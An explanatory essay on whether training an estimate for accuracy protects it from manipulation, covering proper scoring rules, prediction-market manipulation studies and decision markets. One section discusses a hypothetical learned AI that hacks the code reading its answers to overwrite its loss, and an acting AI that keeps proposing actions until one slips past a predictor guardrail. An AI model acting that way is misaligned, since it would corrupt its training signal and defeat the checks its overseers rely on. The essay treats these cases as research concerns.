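# Does training an estimate for accuracy protect it from manipulation once decisions depend on it?

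## The claim that accuracy training keeps an estimate honest

An estimate is a number that should match a fact about the world, such as the probability that a river will flood, the price a house will fetch, or the reward a robot can expect after its next move. People, markets and neural networks all produce estimates. Many are rewarded only for accuracy, whether with money, reputation or a training signal. People often argue that this keeps the estimate honest, because the producer gains nothing by distorting it.

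Suppose a river office forecasts a 30 percent chance of a flood in a certain town this weekend. At first people only read the office's forecasts, and someone compares each one with what happened, so the office builds up a record over the years. Then the town council decides that whenever the forecast exceeds 25 percent, it will open a spillway upstream and pay a contractor to evacuate the low streets. The office works as before, but the contractor now has a stake in the forecast, and opening the spillway affects whether the town floods. The council has become a consumer of the estimate, meaning a person, program or learning process that uses it to choose actions. Paying the office only for accuracy worked well while people merely read the forecast, but does it still protect the forecast once the council acts on it?

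### Scores that reward the true belief

The usual measure of accuracy is squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the office believes the chance of a flood is q but announces p. The squared error it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. With a belief of 0.3, announcing 0.3 gives an expected error of 0.21. Announcing 0.5 to look cautious raises it to 0.25, and announcing 0 to avoid alarm raises it to 0.30.

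A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(p, q) for the expected score of a forecaster who announces p while believing q, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Gneiting and Raftery trace the name to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to Good in 1952. The quadratic score is squared error with its sign flipped. Some writers keep the original sign and minimize the score, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) does under the name Brier score. The other standard example is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), peaks only at p = q.

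Some sensible-looking scores reward misreporting. Under absolute error, |p − y|, an office that believes an event has probability q and announces p expects a penalty of q + p(1 − 2q), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This penalty is linear in p, so the office does best by announcing 0 if it believes 0.3, and 1 if it believes 0.7.

Gneiting and Raftery also prove a general result that explains why proper scoring rules work. Under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score, S(q, q), is a convex function of the forecaster's belief q. For the quadratic score, it is the U-shaped curve −q(1 − q). Announcing p amounts to choosing the tangent to the curve at p, and the forecaster's expected score is that tangent's value at the true belief q. Tangents to a U-shaped curve lie below it except where they touch it, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score by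 announcing q.

The proof assumes that q stays the same whatever p the forecaster picks. The term q(1 − q) in the formula for squared error comes from the event's uncertainty, and an office that can't affect the river can't reduce it. If the announcement affects the river, the office can reduce that term through its choice of p, and the proof no longer applies.

The same mathematics applies to training a statistical model. Training picks the parameters with the best average score on past data, and maximum likelihood, the standard method, uses the logarithmic score. By default, a neural network has no private belief separate from its output, so for a network, propriety means that the average loss is lowest when the output matches how often the event occurs given the inputs.

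Calibration is a related but weaker property. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. An office that announces the long-run flood rate every weekend, whatever the weather, is calibrated, but its forecasts are nearly useless. Gneiting and Raftery likewise note that forecasts built from historical climate averages are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, their term for how concentrated a forecast is.

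### Correction one case at a time

A proper score identifies the best forecast to announce when the announcement doesn't affect the outcome. It doesn't explain why training would discourage forecasts that influence the outcome, since a loss measures only the gap between the two, and changing either one can reduce it. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019) takes up this puzzle in *Partial Agency*, where he begins by calling his intuitions very rough. He asks how an optimization process can move beliefs toward reality without ever moving reality toward beliefs.

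Demski answers that training corrects a predictor one case at a time. Suppose a network answers question x₁ and then question x₂, and a slightly wrong answer to x₁ would change the world so that the true answer to x₂, call it y₂, becomes trivial to guess. If the wrong answer adds 0.1 to the loss on x₁ and takes 1.0 off the loss on x₂, the manipulation lowers the total loss. But gradient descent, which nudges each of the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the two corrections separately. The correction from x₁ pushes against whatever weights produced the wrong answer. The correction from x₂ treats y₂ as fixed, so it strengthens the weights that guessed y₂ but not the weights that made y₂ easy to guess. Training therefore penalizes the manipulation for the added loss on x₁ without reinforcing it for the larger reduction on x₂.

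Manipulation could still survive by luck, if the same weights happen to spoil the first answer and exploit the second. Demski thinks this arrangement is fragile. Other parts of the network can also learn to give the easy answer, and they get credit for it without incurring the loss on x₁. As they grow, the manipulating part's share of the credit shrinks until it no longer makes up for that loss. In the discussion under the essay, Demski extends the point to Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis by how well it has predicted. A hypothesis with little weight can benefit from a dominant hypothesis's manipulation, and it keeps gaining weight until the manipulator has too little influence to manipulate anything.

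Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, is by contrast designed to credit an action with rewards that arrive later. The program can therefore learn to give up some reward now for an easier situation afterwards.

A second essay, *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), uses this difference. Demski argues there that a predictor can be corrected directly, because whatever happened is the right answer. A program that learns to act receives rewards, but these don't show which of its many past actions earned them or what other actions would have brought. The usual solution, called actor-critic learning, is to train two parts. The critic learns to predict how much reward will follow from a situation, and the policy, which chooses the actions, learns from those predictions. If the predicted total goes up after an action, the action was probably good.

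The design works only if the acting part can't tamper with the critic. Demski therefore describes the predictive layer as "incorruptible" and has it supply the corrections for everything else. Without that protection, perception learns from reward and drifts toward whatever is pleasant to perceive. Byrnes (2021) illustrates this in *Reward Is Not Enough* with an imagined man named Ned, whose whole brain adjusts itself after anything bad to make the bad thing less likely next time. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The update makes camping less appealing, as it should, but it also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound and less likely to recognize a spider when he sees one.

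According to this claim, training a predictor for accuracy gives it no incentive to change the world, and isolating it from reward prevents the part of the system that chooses actions from distorting its estimates.

In a self-described slightly crazy essay, Demski finds the two-part design inelegant, because it needs two learning processes where one might do, and impractical, because somebody has to decide which facts are worth predicting and how much computing power each deserves. Those are practical considerations, and letting them into the predictive layer is how corruption starts. Stability seems to have worried Demski most. A system that pursues reward with one part and accuracy with another resembles two agents, and a capable acting part might have an incentive to remove the separation that made it capable. Demski also concedes that some methods learn to act without any critic, though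 their corrections are much noisier.

Byrnes answers the worry about stability by arguing that a person who owns a chess program or a pocket calculator doesn't mind that it lacks their goals and has no wish to rewire it. He would likewise refuse to have his own eyesight optimized for pleasure, because accurate eyesight serves him better. This is a good reply about stability, though Byrnes adds that the parts of a divided agent might still try to trick each other. But a calculator gives the right answer to every sum its owner can enter, while a learned critic is only approximately right, and a policy that constantly relies on it will reach cases where it is wrong.

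### Wei Dai's objection

Demski's argument concerns what training rewards and leaves open what training produces. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the same forums, raised this second question in a comment under *Partial Agency*. Dai supposes that training yields a mesa-optimizer, a network that runs its own internal search for ways to reach some goal. The goal might be a low loss, where "loss" means the number stored at a particular place in the computer's memory. Such a network would answer a very wide range of questions well, because good answers normally lower that number. With a good enough model of its surroundings, it could instead output a string that exploits a flaw in the code reading its answers, take over the machine and overwrite the number.

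Dai had at first been more hopeful. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes a question-answering system that learns only from randomly chosen episodes in which no person sees its answer. Dai wrote that the system can't cheat if the only thing that reads the answer is a simple automatic comparison with the correct label. Alex Turner replied that the comparison runs on a physical machine, which the answer can affect, and Dai added a note recording a change of mind. Paul Christiano pointed out that gradient descent doesn't select for answers that tamper with the machine. Dai accepted this and restated the problem using two networks. One minimizes the true distance between answer and label, and the other minimizes whatever distance the machine reports. They behave identically in every training episode without tampering,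 so training can't select for the first over the second. Even the first network might lower its loss by changing the label. Designers need a network that minimizes loss while acting as though it had no influence on the label, and Dai thought that a rather unnatural thing for training to find.

A commenter under Demski's essay thought the scenario unlikely because goals that arise inside networks should be simple and easy to read off the input, just as evolution gave animals pain rather than a concern for spreading their DNA. A goal about a memory cell, the commenter argued, requires an elaborate model of the computer. Dai answered that with varied enough data and long enough training, the simpler goals would score worse and lose out. Demski had already granted that the parasite argument weakens here, because once a single coherent structure plans the manipulation and collects the benefit,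 little is left for free riders. Both sides argued from intuition, without experiments.

Seven years later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave the claim its most developed formal version. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a network that estimates the probability of statements about the world. Training is "consequence-invariant", which means that its objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and a starting prior, never on what happens after someone uses a prediction. The intended effect, according to *AI Safety* (2026), is that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing the change does nothing for its training objective. The dataset also records most text as claims that somebody made, so that the network learns to explain human motives rather than adopt them.

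In reply to the kind of worry Dai raised, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could do serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across a great many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among randomly initialized networks and that nothing in training searches for them. From assumptions about that rarity and about the course of training, they prove that training has only a small probability of producing a predictor whose guarded use carries harm above a set threshold. The proof depends on the rarity assumption, which the paper supports with arguments but no measurements. Still, this reply is more definite than any in the 2019 exchange, because Bengio and colleagues state what would have to be false for the danger to be real.

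### Five ways the claim could fail

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they stress that an honest predictor can be mistaken. An honestly made estimate can therefore still mislead whoever uses it. In the river office example, the council could end up with a bad estimate in five ways.

- Misreporting: the forecaster gains by stating something other than its belief. The director of the office might own shares in the evacuation firm, so that accuracy is no longer the only thing that pays. Dai's loss-seeking network belongs here as well.
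- Outside interference: someone with a stake in the decision or the payout pushes the estimate, its inputs or the outcome that settles it. The contractor could pour water into a rain gauge, and the office would report in good faith what the gauge implies.
- Selection on error: the consumer picks the option with the highest estimate and so tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. If ten towns share one pump crew and the crew goes wherever the forecast is worst, it will often go where the office has overestimated the danger.
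- Influence on the outcome: the forecast changes the probability of what it forecasts, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose the open spillway cuts the chance of a flood from 30 percent to 5. Any announcement above 25 percent then opens the spillway and turns out too high, while any announcement of 25 or less leaves the chance at 30 and turns out too low. A fixed point is a prediction that is still correct after people have acted on it, and this town doesn't have one.
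- Targets built from the estimate itself: the office saves time by grading Thursday's forecast against Friday's forecast instead of against the river. An error that both days share never shows up.

Misreporting is the only one of the five cases in which the estimator is dishonest. In the other four, the office can report exactly what it believes, under a proper score, and the council can still make a bad decision.

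The formal argument for Scientist AI is explicitly aimed at misreporting by the predictor. It assumes that nobody has adversarially curated the training data, and it rules out feedback from the predictor's deployed outputs into training. Influence on the outcome needs separate handling. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the same project, proposes asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. Bengio and colleagues also put harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes out of scope, yet they intend the predictor to serve as a guardrail that blocks an acting system's proposals when the predicted harm is too high. If the acting system keeps proposing actions until one passes, it selects for errors in the guardrail's estimates, and the action that passes will tend to be one whose danger the guardrail has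 honestly underestimated.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection on error is the least intuitive of the five because it needs only a comparison, with no bad actor or feedback. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it the name decision analysts use and showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

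Suppose a consumer must choose among ten options, each truly worth 0. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 1, so each is as likely to be too low as too high. The consumer picks the option with the highest estimate. The chance that all ten estimates fall below a value x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one does, and the average of the highest estimate is about 1.54. On average, then, the consumer expects 1.54 and gets 0. The highest estimate is too high in all but about one in 1,024 tries. The other nine estimates average about −0.17, so all ten average 0, and an auditor who checked them all would find no bias.

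The effect grows with the number of options, from 0.85 standard deviations with three to about 3.2 with a thousand. With thirty it is about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, because a clearly better option is chosen on merit, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They later found an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007, *Correction to*). For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first reported, even though the consumer picks the best option 73 percent of the time. When the true values lie two standard deviations apart, the consumer picks the best option 92 percent of the time and the average disappointment is still 0.21.

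Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with prior knowledge of similar options, which pulls extreme values back toward the ordinary. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) notes that an article Gelman co-wrote, published a year after theirs, used the same kind of analysis and that almost nobody cited it.

To see how the adjustment works, suppose the true values of the ten options also vary, around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate adds an independent error of the same size. The highest estimate now averages about 2.18. Half the variance in the estimates is error, so the best guess at an option's true value is half its estimate. A consumer who halves every estimate expects an average of 1.09 from the top option and gets 1.09 on average. Halving every estimate preserves their order, so the consumer still chooses the same option, but now knows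 not to pay 1.5 for it. When some estimates are noisier than others, the choice can change too. An estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 1 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8, so the second option becomes the better choice.

Perfect accuracy training would already make this correction, because the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average true value given the inputs, which in the example is the halved estimate. Real training falls short of this because its data is finite, and it fits the model to the cases in that data. A consumer that searches widely will compare options unlike those cases, and for these options neither the training nor a prior drawn from the same data shows how far to shrink the estimate.

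## Prediction markets where traders have something else at stake

The council in the river example could consult a prediction market instead of the office. People in the market trade contracts that pay $1 if the town floods and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents works as a forecast of 20 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 30 percent expects to gain 10 cents on every contract bought at 20, and buying pushes the price up. Trading therefore moves the price toward a forecast based on what the traders jointly know. But the evacuation contractor can trade too, and might accept a loss on contracts to lift the price above 25 cents, the council's threshold for acting.

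### Why a distorted price should correct itself

Some markets use an automated trader that always offers a price. In a version designed by the economist Robin Hanson, it pays people by the logarithmic score from the previous section. After the weekend, whoever moved the price from p to q receives a fixed amount, say $1,000, times the score of q minus the score of p. Someone who trades once and has no other stake does best by moving the price to their true belief.

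Suppose the best-informed traders know that the chance of a flood is 20 percent, and the contractor moves the price from 20 cents to 30. On average the contractor loses 1,000 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7)], or about $26, and whoever moves the price back gains the same amount, so the contractor in effect pays other traders to undo the manipulation. But the payment falls quickly as the push gets smaller. Correcting a 20-point push earns about $92, and correcting a 5-point push earns only about $7.

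Hanson goes further and argues that manipulators should make prices more accurate. *Rah Price Manipulators*, an essay on his blog, compares them to noise traders, people whose trades have nothing to do with what a contract is worth. Informed traders profit at the expense of noise traders, so a market with more noise attracts more informed traders. The essay grants that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if everyone else's behavior stays fixed, but claims that prices become more accurate on average once other people have adjusted to the presence of manipulators.

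Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, turned this argument into a model. Their manipulator wants the price near some target, and the other traders don't know exactly where the target is. They can subtract the push they expect, so the average target has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part of the push acts as noise. More noise makes it more profitable to be informed, which gives traders more reason to become informed and can improve average accuracy. This works only if other traders can find out what the contract is worth.

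In a laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some traders extra based on the median price. The other traders anticipated the biased orders and discounted them, and prices remained as accurate as before. But this was a fairly easy test. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) point out in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* that prices in those markets didn't fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators. They also describe an experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) in which manipulators made prices completely uninformative. Inexperienced people who forecast from those prices did worse than chance, with forecasts that ran opposite to the truth.

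Outside the laboratory, the economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied American election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look more likely to win. They also placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The attempts they documented moved prices only briefly. These studies did much to persuade economists that manipulation rarely lasts, but nobody knows what the historical prices would have been without manipulation, and 15 bets are too few to detect a small lasting effect.

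Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that much of the evidence for accurate prediction markets comes from exchanges that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars. Some newer platforms allow positions worth millions. In the paper's simulations, a rich trader with a mistaken belief shifts the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's money. The shift is temporary, but it lasts longer when other traders learn slowly or follow the price.

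### Small pushes that lasted

Measuring what happens after someone pushes a market's price requires many markets and a comparison group. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found both on Manifold, a site where users create markets on almost anything and trade in a play currency. During the experiment, users could convert the currency into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Manifold's prices had a good record, with events priced near 40 percent having happened about 40 percent of the time.

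Rasooly and Rozzi took 817 markets and randomly chose whether to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5, or leave it alone. They excluded markets with fewer than 10 traders and any that would have cost more than 200 units, or $2, to move. Right after the bets, the difference in price between the upward and downward groups was 10 points greater than it would have been without them. If other traders had undone the pushes, this gap would have closed.

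The gap closed only partly. It was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, when a little over half of the original push remained. Most of the first month's correction came in the first week. Some markets had settled by day 60, and the gap among those still open was 5.9 points.

The push faded faster in busier markets. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33 percent of it disappeared within a week, compared with 17 percent in the others. The difference was largest for recent trading: about half of the push disappeared within a week in markets with more trading in the previous day, and only about a fifth in the others. For questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, 47 percent disappeared within a week, compared with 23 percent for other questions. Only about 9 percent of the markets had a matching Metaculus question,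 so that comparison is imprecise. Busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, nearly two thirds of the push remained after a week.

The Metaculus result fits Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation of why pushes last. In their model, a trader who starts with belief π and sees a price p moves to the belief λp + (1 − λ)π, where λ measures how much the trader learns from the price. If λ is 0, traders bet against the push and the price moves back part of the way. If λ is 1, everyone accepts the new price as the right probability and it doesn't move back. A second source of forecasts gives traders something other than the price to learn from. This is a problem for using markets as forecasters, because people who trust a price are less likely to correct it.

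The size of the push probably also mattered. After a 5-point move, the price is still a believable probability, and traders can make little money by correcting it, as the $7 in the earlier example suggests. Larger pushes might well fade faster. The play currency doesn't seem to explain the result, because Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and followed them for about a week. Prices again moved part of the way back, but the markets pushed up stayed above those pushed down throughout.

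An error of 5 points matters to the council only near its threshold. If the price would be 22 cents without manipulation and the contractor pushes it to 27 and keeps it there, the council opens the spillway. The contractor only needs the price to be slightly wrong on the day the council checks it.

### Moving the outcome instead of the price

All these manipulators tried to move a price away from an outcome they couldn't affect. A trader can also buy a contract and then change the outcome. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs of this on Polymarket, a large prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. (The first author is David Dai, not the Wei Dai of the previous section.)

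On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above where it began. A new window opens every five minutes. At first the contract settled on single price readings from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Traders keep prices on those exchanges close together, so someone holding the "up" contract could buy Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange, in the last few seconds and sometimes lift the combined price above its starting level. The price is usually close to that level, because in half of all windows Bitcoin moves by less than 0.07 percent.

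Dai and colleagues measured net flow on Binance, the difference between buying and selling by traders who accept a quoted price. Once the contract was live, net flow in the last ten seconds of a window was about 50 percent higher than before Polymarket offered any such Bitcoin contracts. In about 6 percent of windows, the contract was still near even odds ten seconds before the end, so a push to the Bitcoin price could easily decide it. Late flow rose about 3.9 times as much in those windows as in the rest, and about a quarter of the late price move reversed within the next ten seconds. If traders had been reacting to news, the price should have stayed where it was.

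To see whether the pushes worked, Dai and colleagues compared each window's final net flow with the typical ten-second flow earlier in the same window. They classed the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, as manipulated without looking at the contract's price or result. In these windows, the final flow was at least 16 times the typical one. When one side in a manipulated window stood at 90 to 100 percent ten seconds before the end and the late flow went against it, that side lost 34 percent of the time. In normal windows, favorites this strong lost 1 percent of the time.

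Some of that difference would exist without any manipulator. A large late sale lowers the price whatever the seller's motive, and the 1 percent figure is an average over normal windows, which include both late buying and late selling. The evidence of intent is mostly that late trading grew when the contract appeared, was largest where moving the price could be profitable, and moved the price only briefly.

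Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the obvious innocent explanation, hedging. A dealer who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. First, once a contract is nearly certain to pay, its value barely responds to small moves in Bitcoin, so the dealer has almost nothing to offset. Yet late trading overturned such contracts a third of the time. Second, the dealers' exposure built up steadily through the window, while the matching Bitcoin purchases came in a burst at the end.

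The blockchain also records how much each account, or wallet, won and lost. Dai and colleagues labeled a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. Of roughly 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Over about two months, they made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the other windows. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and professional dealers lost the remaining $0.6 million.

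These sums are weaker evidence than the trading pattern, because the labels depend on profit. Selecting the most profitable wallets in a set of windows will turn up large profits even if some owners were merely lucky, and lucky traders would also break even elsewhere. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could qualify through luck or unrelated information. The $8.2 million is best read as what the most successful traders won in windows with suspicious trading, and some of it may be unrelated to manipulation.

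The remedy was to settle the contract on an average price, which Polymarket began doing in August 2026, after Bloomberg reported on a first version of the study in July. From August 14 the average covered 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far as before. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second average. Before the switch, when late flow went against a favorite priced at 90 percent or more, the favorite lost 27 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent in normal windows. After it, with the odds taken at the start of the averaging minute, the figures were 2.5 and 2.0 percent.

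An average would reduce the effect of an honest late trade just as much, so the change in traders' behavior is better evidence. After the switch, late trading was no longer concentrated in the windows near even odds, and Dai and colleagues found little evidence that manipulators had instead spread their attempts to move the price over the full minute. They also followed 921 wallets that had met their definition of a manipulator before the switch. Those wallets had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, but made $8,000 in the later period. A group chosen for past profits would probably do worse later anyway, but a drop this large, together with the change in trading, suggests that the opportunity had gone.

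A longer contract seems to help too. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same single-reading rule, but late flow on Binance rose by only about 7 percent when it settled, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. Bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price over a longer window, so a push of a given size decides the result less often.

The usual defense of prediction markets, that better-informed traders can profit by correcting the price, doesn't apply when the manipulator makes the outcome match the bet. If traders learned to expect this interference, an accurate price would include the chance of it and would be a good forecast of a rigged result. The river market has the same weakness if it settles on a rain gauge that the contractor can tamper with.

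### Traders who want to sway a decision

A trader who wants to influence a decision may care much more about the decision than about trading profits. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, give the example of a health agency that runs a market on next season's flu and orders vaccine according to the final price. A vaccine maker may know a lot about flu, but it also sells more vaccine if the market price is high.

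One model has two traders, Alice and Bob, in a market that pays traders by Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule. Alice receives a private signal about the flu and sets a price. Bob sees her price, combines it with his own signal and sets the final price. Alice also earns an outside payment that rises with the final price, so she wants Bob to think her signal was high.

Suppose a high signal means a 60 percent chance of a bad season and a low signal means 30 percent. The market pays $1,000 times the change in score, and convincing Bob that the signal was high is worth $400 to Alice. If Bob believed whatever she reported, Alice could report 60 percent after a low signal. She would lose about $184 in the market but gain the $400, so Bob can't trust her report.

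Alice can still convince him by overstating a high signal. With a low signal, she would report at most about 73 percent, because her expected market loss reaches $400 at that point. With a high signal, reporting 73 percent costs her only about $40. Bob can therefore treat any report of 73 percent or more as proof of a high signal and combine it with his own, so the final price reflects everything the two of them know even though Alice's report is false. This fails if persuading Bob is worth much more to Alice when her signal is low than when it is high. In that case, no report lets Bob tell the two cases apart, and some information is lost.

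The solution also depends on Bob knowing that Alice has an outside stake. Suppose he thinks she might not have one. Without a stake, Alice would report 60 percent after a high signal, since she has no reason to pay for an exaggeration. But if she has a stake and a low signal, she will be tempted to report 60 percent too, because doing so costs her $184 and could gain her $400. Bob then can't tell from a report of 60 percent whether her signal was high or low. Chen and colleagues prove that this loss of information is unavoidable whenever the outside stake is uncertain and large enough.

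Hanson and Oprea found that uncertainty about a manipulator could improve prices, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' result. The results differ because in Hanson and Oprea's model uncertainty makes it more profitable for other traders to become informed, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model only Alice can learn her signal. A market on a widely studied election is probably closer to Hanson and Oprea's model, and a market on one company's unreleased product is closer to Chen and colleagues' model.

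Both models assume that people draw the right conclusions from prices. Choo and colleagues tested this assumption in sessions with eight student traders and four student "managers". In each round, one of three states was true. Half the traders learned that one of the other two was false, and the other half learned that the second was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. The traders bought and sold a contract for each state. The managers then saw the transaction prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points if the group chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if it chose a wrong one, and earned 100 whatever the true state if it kept the status quo.

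In some rounds, two of the traders would earn 1,000 points if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether the round included these manipulators. In the other half, only the manipulators knew, and everyone else knew only that there was a 50 percent chance of manipulators.

The manipulators made prices less accurate. Without them, the true state had the highest price in more than 90 percent of rounds. That share fell to 75 percent when everyone knew manipulators were present, and to 68 percent when the other traders could only suspect it.

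Suspicion led managers to vote worse even in rounds without manipulators, when prices were almost as informative as they could be. When managers knew the market had no manipulators, 89 percent of their votes went to the state with the highest price. When they suspected manipulation, 76 percent did, and votes for the status quo rose from 2 to 13 percent. Their votes were then worth an average of 237 points, 37 percent less than the 374 they would have averaged by always voting for the state with the highest price.

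The managers had some reason to be suspicious, since manipulators were present in about half the rounds and nobody told the managers which. But if they had followed the highest price in every round, manipulated or not, they would still have averaged 242 points, far more than the safe 100. In the manipulated rounds, their votes earned less than the status quo would have, partly because many voted for a state that was less likely according to the prices. The participants were students in short, artificial rounds, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real agency. Even so, the results show that an accurate price can lose much of its value when its users can't tell whether to trust it.

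Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who may trade, to reduce manipulation and reassure the people who use the prices. The large platforms have begun to police election bets. Polymarket had a team of 16 looking for insider trading and manipulation before the November midterms, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). Its American site requires real names, but its larger international site lets people trade anonymously with cryptocurrency, which leaves other traders in Bob's position. Polymarket's head of investigations told NPR that her team had always been able to find out who was potentially behind a suspicious account. Kalshi, its main competitor, blocks campaign staff whose names appear in federal election records, and said in July that it had stopped dozens of them. At least one staffer told NPR they had got around the block.

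## Markets whose prices choose the action

So far, the council in the river example has watched a single price and acted when it crossed a threshold. In a 1999 article, Robin Hanson proposed having traders bet on the outcome of each possible action. The council would open one market on whether the town floods if the spillway opens, and another on whether it floods if the spillway stays shut. When trading ends, the council would take the action with the lower flood price. It would settle the bets on that action as usual and refund the bets on the other. A set of markets like this is called a decision market.

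Hanson later called government by decision markets "futarchy". *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from Manifold's newsletter, describes how it would work. Citizens decide democratically what they want and how to measure it, traders bet on which policy would raise that measure most, and the government adopts the policy that the prices favor. A company could use the same method to decide whether to fire its chief executive, with one market on its share price if it does and another on its share price if it doesn't.

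The single flood forecast could make itself wrong by changing what the council did. Asking about each action separately avoids that problem but creates two new ones. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy can now profit by lying, and even when forecasters are honest, the prices can mislead people about what an action would cause.

### Only the chosen action gets a score

The council can check a forecast only for the action it takes, because nobody finds out what the other action would have done. In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed how this rewards lying, using an example that Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025). In the river town's version, the council can repair a levee in one of two ways. The first repair has a 50 percent chance of lasting the winter and the second has a 25 percent chance. An expert who knows both figures gives a forecast for each,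 and the council adopts the repair with the higher forecast. In spring it pays the expert by the logarithmic score, but only for the forecast about that repair.

If the expert is honest, the council adopts the first repair and the expert's expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5, or about −0.693. Suppose instead that the expert reports 20 percent for the first repair and an honest 25 percent for the second. The council adopts the second, and the expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.562. The expert has no stake in either repair but still scores higher by lying. The expert's record wouldn't reveal the lie, because if the same thing happened every year, the adopted repairs would hold a quarter of the time, as forecast.

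Proper scoring rules normally prevent manipulation because the forecaster can't choose which event the score depends on. An honest forecast gets its worst average score when the odds are even, so an expert who can influence the choice of action prefers one whose result is easy to predict.

In Hudson's medical example, certain intensive care patients have a 90 percent chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20 percent chance with extra care. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecast averages about −0.325 for ordinary care and −0.500 for extra care, because the outcome of ordinary care is easier to predict. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the 90 percent truthfully and claiming that extra care would be even more dangerous. The unit then withholds extra care, and 90 percent of the patients die, as forecast.

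Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids the problem if a single expert gives the forecasts and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "holds" and "fails" would not change the payment. It therefore pays as much for accurately forecasting a near-certain disaster as for accurately forecasting a near-certain success.

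Markets have a further difficulty because they pay each trader for improving on the previous price. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. Market prices give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's real chance is only one third. If the trader reports this, the company chooses wind and cancels the bets on solar, so the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse option, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point under the quadratic score for correcting the solar price.

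People who design such systems still treat this problem as unsolved. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda that considers markets for governance decisions, cites Othman and Sandholm's result as one reason it is hard to use markets to make real decisions.

### Sometimes taking the worse action

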